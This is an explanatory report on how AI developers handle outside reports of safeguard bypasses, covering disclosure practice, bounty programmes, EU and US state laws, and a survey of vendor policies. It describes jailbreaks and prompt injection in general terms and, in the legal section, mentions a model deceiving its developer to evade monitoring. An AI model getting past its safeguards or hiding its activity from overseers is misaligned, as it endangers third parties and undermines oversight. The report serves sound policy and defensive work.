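# How AI developers handle vulnerability reports: reporting routes, jailbreak bounties and disclosure of known safety limits

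## How vulnerability reporting works, and what is different about AI models

Vulnerability reporting is the practice of telling a company about a weakness in its product so that the company can fix it before someone exploits it. Reports usually come from outsiders, such as security researchers, academics or customers. Software companies have received them for decades and have a settled routine for handling them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, receive them too. But some of their reports describe a way of wording a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse, and the routine was not designed for this kind of weakness.

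The standard process for software is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The reporter informs the company privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. This process grew out of a long dispute. Vendors wanted researchers to keep quiet until a fix existed, however long that took. Researchers objected that silence left customers exposed to a danger they didn't know about, and some published immediately, a practice called full disclosure, although attackers could read the details too. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures between the two sides since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call the eventual settlement a "hard-won compromise". Many people still say "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC avoids the phrase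 because each side uses it to call the other irresponsible.

### The routine in software

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which staff at the CERT Coordination Center have since revised online, gives a full account of how vulnerability reporting works. Suppose a researcher discovers that a program lets strangers read a customer's files. She is the finder, and she is also the reporter if she contacts the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the program. In her private report, she names the exact version, explains how she found the problem and what an attacker could do with it, and includes a proof of concept, which is a set of instructions or a short piece of code that reproduces the problem. She also gives the date of any upcoming conference talk.

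The vendor acknowledges the report, does a quick, shallow check that it describes a real problem, and ranks it against the others in the queue. Its engineers then reproduce the fault, look for the cause and write a fix. CERT/CC warns against the common shortcut of blocking the exact behaviour in the proof of concept without fixing the cause, which leaves other routes to the same fault open.

While the engineers work on the fix, the researcher says nothing in public, and this period is called the embargo. The vendor tells her when it expects to release the fix, she agrees to publish on the same day, and she may test the fix beforehand. Each side drafts an advisory, a public notice that describes the weakness and how to remove it, and sends the draft to the other for comment. One of them also obtains a number for the weakness from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public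 catalogue that the MITRE Corporation manages, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. On the agreed day, the vendor releases the fix and both sides publish their advisories. The deployers, the organisations that run the software, then have to install the fix.

Vendors and reporters can often handle this themselves. When they can't, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may step in. CERT/CC suggests turning to a coordinator when the vendor hasn't responded for about two weeks, when the weakness affects several vendors, or when the reporter wants to stay anonymous. CERT/CC then contacts the vendor itself and typically publishes 45 days after its first attempt, whether or not the vendor replies, unless it agrees on another date with the reporter.

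A disclosure programme consists of a published policy and a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, which may be an elaborate form or just an email address. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that also pays for valid reports. *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, considers how far such methods carry over to AI. The agencies kept the distinction and, according to the trade publication Professional Security, call the two types Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes. Whether or not a company pays for reports, a short list of known vulnerabilities is little evidence of its product's quality. CERT/CC points out that the company may lack a working channel, or may have a history of threatening legal action against people who report vulnerabilities.

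### Safeguards and the ways around them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a network. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training that teaches it to refuse. Others are separate from it, such as a classifier, an AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the NCSC's caveat that none of these measures is foolproof.

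A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, compares it to a recipe because someone who has it can keep getting accurate, harmful answers throughout the many exchanges that a harmful project needs. That makes it a much bigger problem than a model that says something toxic once.

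In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting text where the model will read it, such as in a web page or an email. The text makes the model act against the user. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is trying to get a forbidden answer from the model.

Reports to an AI company can therefore concern three different kinds of problem. The first is a security hole in the company's own systems, such as a bug that shows one customer another customer's conversations. The established reporting process handles this well because the product at fault is ordinary software. The second is a safeguard bypass. The third is harmful or faulty behaviour that involves no attacker, such as a chatbot giving bad mental health advice to someone who asked in good faith.

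Whether a flaw in a model counts as a security vulnerability depends on what the company has built around the model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses prompt injection as its example. Planted text may do little harm in a basic chatbot, but the same technique is a security vulnerability in an assistant with access to its user's email and calendar, where it could do much more damage.

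### What breaks when the product is a model

Difficulties begin when the developer tries to reproduce the reported flaw. A software bug normally appears every time someone follows the steps. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next, and one bad answer proves little. Cattell and colleagues compare this with a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is close to worthless, and even thousands may lead only to an update of the training data. A report that describes an easy way to get messages past the filter is far more useful. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reporters state how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output.

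Developers also change hosted models without showing users which version they are using. If a jailbreak stops working a week after it is reported, the reporter cannot tell whether the cause is a fix, an unrelated update or chance variation in the model's responses.

Even if the developer reproduces the problem, its engineers cannot find a faulty line of code to correct. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that attackers exploit patterns the model learned from data, not instructions a programmer wrote. Cattell and colleagues write that a developer may have to retrain the model, modify its architecture or redefine its purpose to remove the behaviour.

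Sometimes it is unclear who should receive a vulnerability report. CERT/CC had this problem with a vulnerability note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. All such classifiers are open to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the classifier err. The method's inventors could write another paper, but that would not fix any product. Developers who had built classifiers into products could act, but CERT/CC had no way to identify them all. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), including researchers from the Software Engineering Institute, examined what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. They found no clear line of communication between the academics who know about flaws in algorithms and the people on the operational side.

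The sources disagree most about fixes. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) expected fixes to be slow and imperfect. A patch would often only partly fix the vulnerability, and it would cost the developer money or make the system perform worse. Later tests support the expectation that fixes would be imperfect. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, even though safeguards had improved.

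The claim that fixes are slow is more doubtful. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has seen more fixes than most people, but he also has an interest in developers taking reports from outsiders. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also update it for every user at once, without waiting for deployers to install anything, though it cannot do this for copies of a model it has released for download. Both sides are probably partly right, since a developer can often block the reported jailbreak quickly and still have no protection against the next one.

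Two other conclusions in the CSET brief apply less well today. Lohn and Hoffman wrote in March 2022, before ChatGPT, when attacks on machine learning were brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. They judged such attacks more useful as warnings than dangerous. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite Russian cybercriminals who had used jailbreaks. They also cited research by one of the two, which found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. CSET's advice to inform users as well as vendors also needs care. It makes sense when an outsider attacks a system that the user relies on, but someone who jailbreaks a model is a user, so a detailed warning to users also informs attackers.

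One technique may also work on several companies' models, a kind of flaw Longpre and Appel call transferable. Software has a similar problem with shared components, but a company can list the components in its product. Rival models have no shared part that anyone could look up, so the only way to learn whether a jailbreak transfers is to try it. A reporter who tells one developer may leave the others exposed. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks in widely used models as coordination problems, not as bugs of a single vendor. In software, a finder calls in a coordinator when something about the case is unusual, but most universal jailbreaks may need one.

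Proof of a flaw in an AI model can also be dangerous in itself. The researcher can demonstrate the file-reading bug by displaying a harmless test file, but to show that a jailbreak gets a model to explain a chemical weapon, she needs the explanation, or enough of it for an expert to judge. Everyone who stores or forwards her report handles dangerous text. Fixing the model does not make that text safe to publish, because the instructions work without the model. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime whatever the motive. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an open-source reporting form, lists the lack of guidance on such cases among the main defects of existing reporting systems.

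### What counts as a flaw

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a problem in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. On a strict reading, a flaw that lets a model explain how to make a nerve agent may not count as a vulnerability, because the model can give that explanation without leaking its developer's secrets, altering data or going offline.

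Cattell and colleagues proposed the broader word "flaw" to close this gap. They define it as "any unexpected model behavior" outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer sets out intent and scope in a model card, a document describing the model's purpose, expected performance and known limits. In one of their examples, the developer of a malware detector uses the card to promise larger customers a false positive rate of 0.001, which an outsider can test.

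Cattell and colleagues built a procedure on this definition, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The reporter submits samples and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour violates the model card. It may also reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because the reporter picked unrepresentative samples. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data that the reporter cannot see. Once the vendor accepts a flaw, an automatic check repeats the test on later versions, because a behaviour that disappears from one version can return in the next. Cattell and colleagues planned to try the scheme at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, where participants would write statistically valid reports and a panel would settle disputes.

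The card's weakness is that the vendor writes it. Cattell and colleagues let the vendor exclude known problems that it has no intent or ability to resolve within a year. In their example of an acceptable exclusion, a language model comes with no protections, so prompt injection is out of scope. A vendor could use this rule to exclude problems instead of fixing them. Their "common use" clause is a partial remedy, since it brings any use that becomes widespread into scope, even if the vendor never planned for it.

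Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. They trace this definition to several earlier works, including their own 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The definition is nearly the same as CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but widens "security policy" to include safety and other harms. It covers expected behaviour as well as unexpected behaviour, and the policy can be unwritten.

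If a developer admits in its model card that determined attackers can still jailbreak the model, a new jailbreak is hardly unexpected. Under Cattell and colleagues' definition, the developer could argue that it falls within a stated limit. Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, it is still a flaw. This wider definition is vaguer. People can disagree at length about what an implicit policy requires, whereas a number in a model card settles the question. The wider definition is better for deciding which reports a developer should agree to receive, since a developer should not be able to refuse a serious report by citing limits in its own documentation. A written standard helps a good deal in resolving disputes after a report has come in.

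### Whether the mechanism matters

On a simpler view, most of these distinctions are unimportant because the outcome is what matters, and existing rules already cover it. If a weakness helps somebody break into a hospital's network, it hardly matters whether a coding error or a learned pattern was responsible. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability gives this view some support. It does not require a mistake in the code, and CERT/CC lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the possible causes. A jailbreak qualifies if the developer's rules against misuse count as part of its security policy.

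*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argues for applying cybersecurity's disclosure policies to machine learning, and existing practice partly supports this. When Google researchers found an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce its training data, they told OpenAI privately and waited the customary 90 days before publishing, as they would have with a software bug. CERT/CC now takes AI reports into its existing process and can issue CVE numbers for them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the Software Engineering Institute, urges AI researchers to learn what they can from the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed".

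Some law already bases reporting requirements on outcomes. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on disclosure and AI security, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of incidents and characterises them by their harm and impact. But incidents are reported after they happen, and the best time to report a jailbreak is before anyone has used the technique, when it has not yet caused harm.

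The outcome is a good test of whether a report deserves attention, but it is little help in deciding who should repair the flaw, how to check the repair or what the reporter may safely publish, which a disclosure process exists to settle. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, received CVE numbers for prompt injection weaknesses. The CVE system suits LangChain because the library has versions and its users can install a corrected one. When a hosted chatbot is jailbroken, users have no version to look up and no patch to install, and an advisory with enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak would make the technique available to everyone.

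## What laws and official guidance require of developers

When outsiders get past a model's safeguards, its developer may have three legal duties: to accept reports from outsiders (an intake duty), to tell a government when something has gone seriously wrong (an incident duty), and to publish a policy on how it manages dangerous risks (a publication duty). A researcher with a new jailbreak would benefit most from an intake duty, but lawmakers have mostly imposed the other two.

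The main laws are the European Union's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act, and state statutes in California, New York and Illinois. None expressly requires a developer to run a public channel for jailbreak reports, and none requires a developer to tell a government about a jailbreak that nobody has misused. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring such a channel, but the relevant provisions apply only from December 2027 and may not cover every hosted model. This helps explain why Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

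The incident duties differ in who must report, what triggers a report and how fast it is due:

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
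| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | September 2026; other duties December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
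| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

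### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have extra duties.

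Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four situations:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or theft or alteration of them, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
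- a model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form don't count.

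A jailbreak that has hurt nobody fits none of the first three situations. The fourth requires no injury, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a person bypassing the model's safeguards. A jailbreak might still qualify if a user persuaded an agent to hide its activity from the developer's monitoring. Otherwise, a developer could learn of a universal jailbreak that produces nerve agent instructions without having to report it to the state.

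If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A jailbreak that poses such a risk falls under this rule only if it already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

Outsiders can report directly to the state, because the Office of Emergency Services must offer a reporting mechanism that is open to the public. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Anyone reporting an event must also explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and someone reporting a jailbreak that has not been used usually cannot do so.

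SB 53 has one provision that resembles a duty to accept vulnerability reports. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and the report must include "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". A general contact form would probably satisfy this. The provision does not require the developer to reply, investigate or employ anyone who can recognise a serious jailbreak.

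The publication duty may help the researcher more, though indirectly. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If the company promises in its framework to investigate reports of universal jailbreaks, ignoring such a report violates the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that kept calling its safeguards robust after receiving a convincing report to the contrary would find it harder to rely on that exception.

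Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a broader definition of a safety incident. It included a critical failure of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for weapons advice could plausibly have met that test even if no one had been harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency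 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they bring the act into line with California's law.

The printed text of the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) contains the same four situations as California's law and the same requirement for a contact mechanism. The main difference is that a developer has only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. An outsider's message could supply those facts and start the 72 hours.

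BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, lists New York's penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the act exempts accredited colleges in the state while they do academic research on AI models. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, so New York could still set more specific requirements for intake than the act does.

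Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI and the first to require independent safety audits. The act defines an incident the same way as the other two states' laws. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

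From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, including whether it follows its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company published. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. If a framework includes a commitment on handling outsiders' reports, such as reports of jailbreaks, the auditor could check how many the company received and what it did with them. In California and New York, the authorities would have to do that kind of check.

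### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to 3% of that, or €300 million, which is much more than the American penalties.

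Article 55 requires these providers to test their models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak alone does not meet this definition, but one that leads to a single death does, whereas the American definition generally requires a catastrophe.

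The duty to maintain cybersecurity may apply before anyone comes to harm. A recital, part of the preamble that courts consult when they interpret an EU law, lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things providers should consider when they protect a model. On this reading, a provider must defend against jailbreaks, and one that discarded a credible report would struggle to show that it had met this duty. It would still have no obligation to set up a channel for such reports.

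The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for the requirement to report "without undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories also commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, explicitly including jailbreaking.

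The chapter does not require developers to have a channel for receiving vulnerability reports. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release, and the chapter suggests several ways to do this, including anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and collecting user feedback. In the Code's copyright chapter, by contrast, signatories commit to naming a contact point and accepting complaints from rights holders. The Code therefore gives a rights holder with a copyright complaint a firmer route into the company than it gives a researcher who has found a universal jailbreak.

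### Does the Cyber Resilience Act reach hosted models?

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to have and enforce a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy and to provide a contact address for reports. They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about the ones they have fixed. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

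Whether the regulation helps someone who has found a jailbreak depends partly on whether the model is part of a covered product. The regulation applies to hardware and software that a company places on the EU market, including "remote data processing" that the company designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A chatbot app for a phone is covered software, and it cannot work without the model running in the developer's data centre, so the regulation probably covers the hosted model as part of the app. A chatbot available only through a website is probably not covered, because the company has not supplied a product for the remote processing to support. The same model could therefore be covered for one user and not for another. A model that a company releases commercially for download looks more like ordinary software.

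It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, which the regulation defines as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward its user's email easily fits this definition. A jailbreak that yields instructions for making a poison is as hard to classify under this definition as under the CVE programme's. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to "other persons" besides a system's users, so a regulator could argue that such a jailbreak qualifies. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, developers can reasonably disagree.

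Even on the broad reading, a jailbreak known only to its finder would not trigger the 24-hour warning, because the duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness. The finder or the manufacturer may report it voluntarily to a national response team or ENISA.

### Voluntary standards for handling reports

Most of the detailed advice on receiving vulnerability reports is voluntary, including two international standards. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2018, covers how a vendor deals with outsiders, mainly how it receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2019, covers how the vendor's staff verify a report, develop and release a fix, and watch for problems afterwards.

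The state laws give these standards some legal weight. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it incorporates international standards and industry best practice, and must comply with what it wrote. If it cites ISO/IEC 29147 as its way of receiving reports, a regulator could hold it to that standard. But it can also write a framework that covers only other standards.

On 15 July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other agencies published more practical advice in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The other four are the US National Security Agency, Japan's computer emergency response coordination centre and the national cyber security centres of the Netherlands and the UK. The agencies wrote the guidance for software manufacturers and online service providers,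 which includes companies that only host their models. They also state that the Cyber Resilience Act requires all suppliers operating in the EU to maintain disclosure policies. That is broader than the regulation and omits the 2027 start date.

CISA and its partners want companies to publish a policy that is open to anyone, whatever their age or nationality, with the widest possible scope for testing. The company should explain what a report must contain and consider accepting anonymous ones. It should promise safe harbour to researchers who act in good faith, and acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two to three business days. The agencies also recommend keeping reports away from customer support, where staff may overlook them, underrate them or disclose them by accident. By this standard, a general contact form is a poor way to receive jailbreak reports, though it would probably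 satisfy SB 53.

After triage, the company should let the researcher check the fix and should look for other examples of the same class of vulnerability. It should set time frames for repair and publication, which the two sides can adjust. The agencies warn that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same weakness independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Leaks are a particular problem for a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because each developer that needs the warning could leak it.

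The guidance does not mention AI, and some of it needs adapting. It lists repeatedly accessing a system as an example of what a company might prohibit. That makes sense for a database of customer records, but a researcher has to repeat a prompt many times to measure how often a jailbreak works. The agencies also tell companies to avoid silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a weakness without announcing it. One reason is that customers are less likely to install an update when they don't know what it repairs. This reason largely doesn't apply to hosted models, because their users have nothing to install, but the agencies' other reason, accountability, still applies.

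Another recommendation is that researchers exploit a weakness only as far as they need to confirm it. This suits jailbreaks better than it suits much software. With a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, researchers would stop once it was clear that the model would help, so that the report contained as little dangerous text as possible. The developer would then have to accept less than a complete set of instructions as proof.

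Only the British agencies have written official principles specifically for safeguard bypasses. The AI Security Institute and the NCSC published them in *From bugs to bypasses* in September 2025. According to Professional Security, the agencies started from the approach in the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit and drew on the Institute's evaluations of frontier safeguards and its work as a judge in the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest to make AI agents break their rules.

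The agencies say a developer needs good foundational security practices before it invites outsiders to submit bypasses, because it may otherwise mishandle the reports. A bounty is no substitute for these practices. It encourages more reports, which will only add to the backlog if nobody at the company can reproduce a bypass or has the authority to change the safeguard. In terms of the ISO standards, a company should have the handling process in 30111 working before it advertises the reporting channel in 29147.

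Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies also expect significant overheads from triaging and managing reports. Even a programme that pays no rewards therefore needs a budget for staff to separate real bypasses from outputs that only look alarming.

The agencies nevertheless favour such programmes. They hope that reports from outsiders will keep safeguards effective after a model's release, when the developer's pre-launch testing is out of date. They also expect benefits such as more collaboration within the industry, more involvement from security researchers and a chance for those researchers to practise their skills. These benefits are expected rather than measured, and a contest with fixed rules and appointed judges is easier to manage than a permanent channel open to anyone.

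### One jailbreak under each regime

Suppose that in October 2026 a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in a hosted model that a large American developer offers worldwide. The jailbreak makes the model give expert-level help with chemical weapons, among other things. She reports it privately, and neither she nor the developer has any sign that anyone else has used it.

In California, the developer has no incident to report. It must publish a way for people to contact it, but it doesn't have to answer her unless its own framework commits it to doing so. New York and Illinois impose no duties yet. After 1 January 2027, the result in both states would be the same as in California, except that from 2028 an auditor in Illinois could ask what happened to her report.

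Under the EU AI Act, the developer again has no serious incident to report. It still has a continuing duty to reduce systemic risks, and if it signed the Code of Practice, it should check whether its safeguards are still robust enough. The Cyber Resilience Act requires no report either, because nobody has exploited the jailbreak maliciously. That act's duty to have a disclosure policy takes effect in more than a year.

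The researcher cannot require the developer to follow the joint guidance or the British advice. If the developer follows the joint guidance, she hears back within about three business days, discusses a publication date and gets a chance to test the fix. If it also follows the British advice, her report goes to people with the time and skill to assess it.

Suppose that in February 2027 a criminal uses the same jailbreak to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital, and a patient dies. Once the developer learns that its model was involved, it must tell the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Code, that means within ten days for the death, and within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer must also give a warning within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act if the model is part of a covered product and the jailbreak counts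 as a vulnerability.

The developer would probably still not have to report anything in the three American states. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a human directed the attack, so the model was not acting without oversight. If the criminal had used the model's advice to release a nerve agent and killed 60 people, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California.

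## Where a report goes and which flaws are accepted

No law yet expressly requires a public channel for jailbreak reports, so the researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak depends on what each company has chosen to set up. She has to find an address for her report, then check the programme's scope, meaning which products and kinds of flaw it accepts. Many programmes that accept reports of leaked customer data don't accept jailbreaks.

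### Finding the channel

Some companies publish a security.txt file, a text file at a standard place on their website that gives contact details for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's file links to its disclosure policy and to a form on HackerOne, a platform that hosts disclosure programmes for other companies. The file has an expiry date, 31 December 2026, so that nobody relies on old contact details. If a company has no such file, a researcher can look for a policy page on its website or search HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd. Some companies list only an e-mail address. Chatbots often have a feedback button, but it is meant for ordinary users.

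At the largest AI companies, the difficulty is often choosing between several channels. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three e-mail addresses for different kinds of report, and that many AI researchers didn't know about the routes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google runs so many reward programmes that it published an overview of them, *About This Section*, where in early 2025 it advised anyone in doubt to report to the main one.

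Anthropic has separate channels for different kinds of report. Its HackerOne form is for security vulnerabilities. A help page, *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), links to another form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Anthropic also has a paid programme that researchers must apply to join, and an unpaid one, open to anyone, for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Someone whose jailbreak gives help with chemical weapons would have to guess whether to use the form for biological threats.

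Anthropic's public form for reporting biological jailbreaks is a partial exception to a claim by Barton-Cooper and Gleave that researchers who stay outside the bounty programmes have no safe way to send developers a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the help page gives no response time or terms for publication, so the form falls well short of the disclosure process they want. In their experience, getting attention for a finding took personal contacts on the right team, which most researchers don't have.

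### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the reporting channels of 264 AI vendors from nine categories of AI product listed by the market research firm Gartner. For each vendor, they checked security.txt files, bounty platforms and search engines, and then the vendor's own website. They found policies or contact notices from 168 vendors, current to about August 2025.

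The other 96 vendors, or 36% of the 264, had no channel that the team could find. About 40% of the 264 ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure programme without payment, and 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies whose main product is a generative model, only 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws.

To find out which flaws the 48 vendors accepted, the team extracted every passage about AI and sorted the passages by theme. Two of the researchers sorted the same 100 passages independently and mostly agreed. The resulting percentages are shares of the times that policies mentioned a type of flaw, so the denominators are small:

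| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the AI system's security, such as access to other customers' data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

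Only three of the 264 vendors, about 1%, expressly accepted jailbreak reports. Eight mentions put jailbreaks out of scope, and the great majority of vendors had no rule on them either way. The 27% figure is therefore not the share of AI companies that accept jailbreak reports. Because it is based on so few cases, a policy change at two or three companies would alter it a lot.

Piao and colleagues suggest that the figure for model extraction is high because a stolen model puts the vendor's own intellectual property at risk. Policies tended to accept flaws they described by the security rule broken, such as unauthorised access to data. They more often excluded flaws described by technique, such as jailbreaks, or by the model's output. A jailbreak that yields weapons advice mainly endangers people outside the company and its customers, and traditional security policies don't clearly cover harm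 to them.

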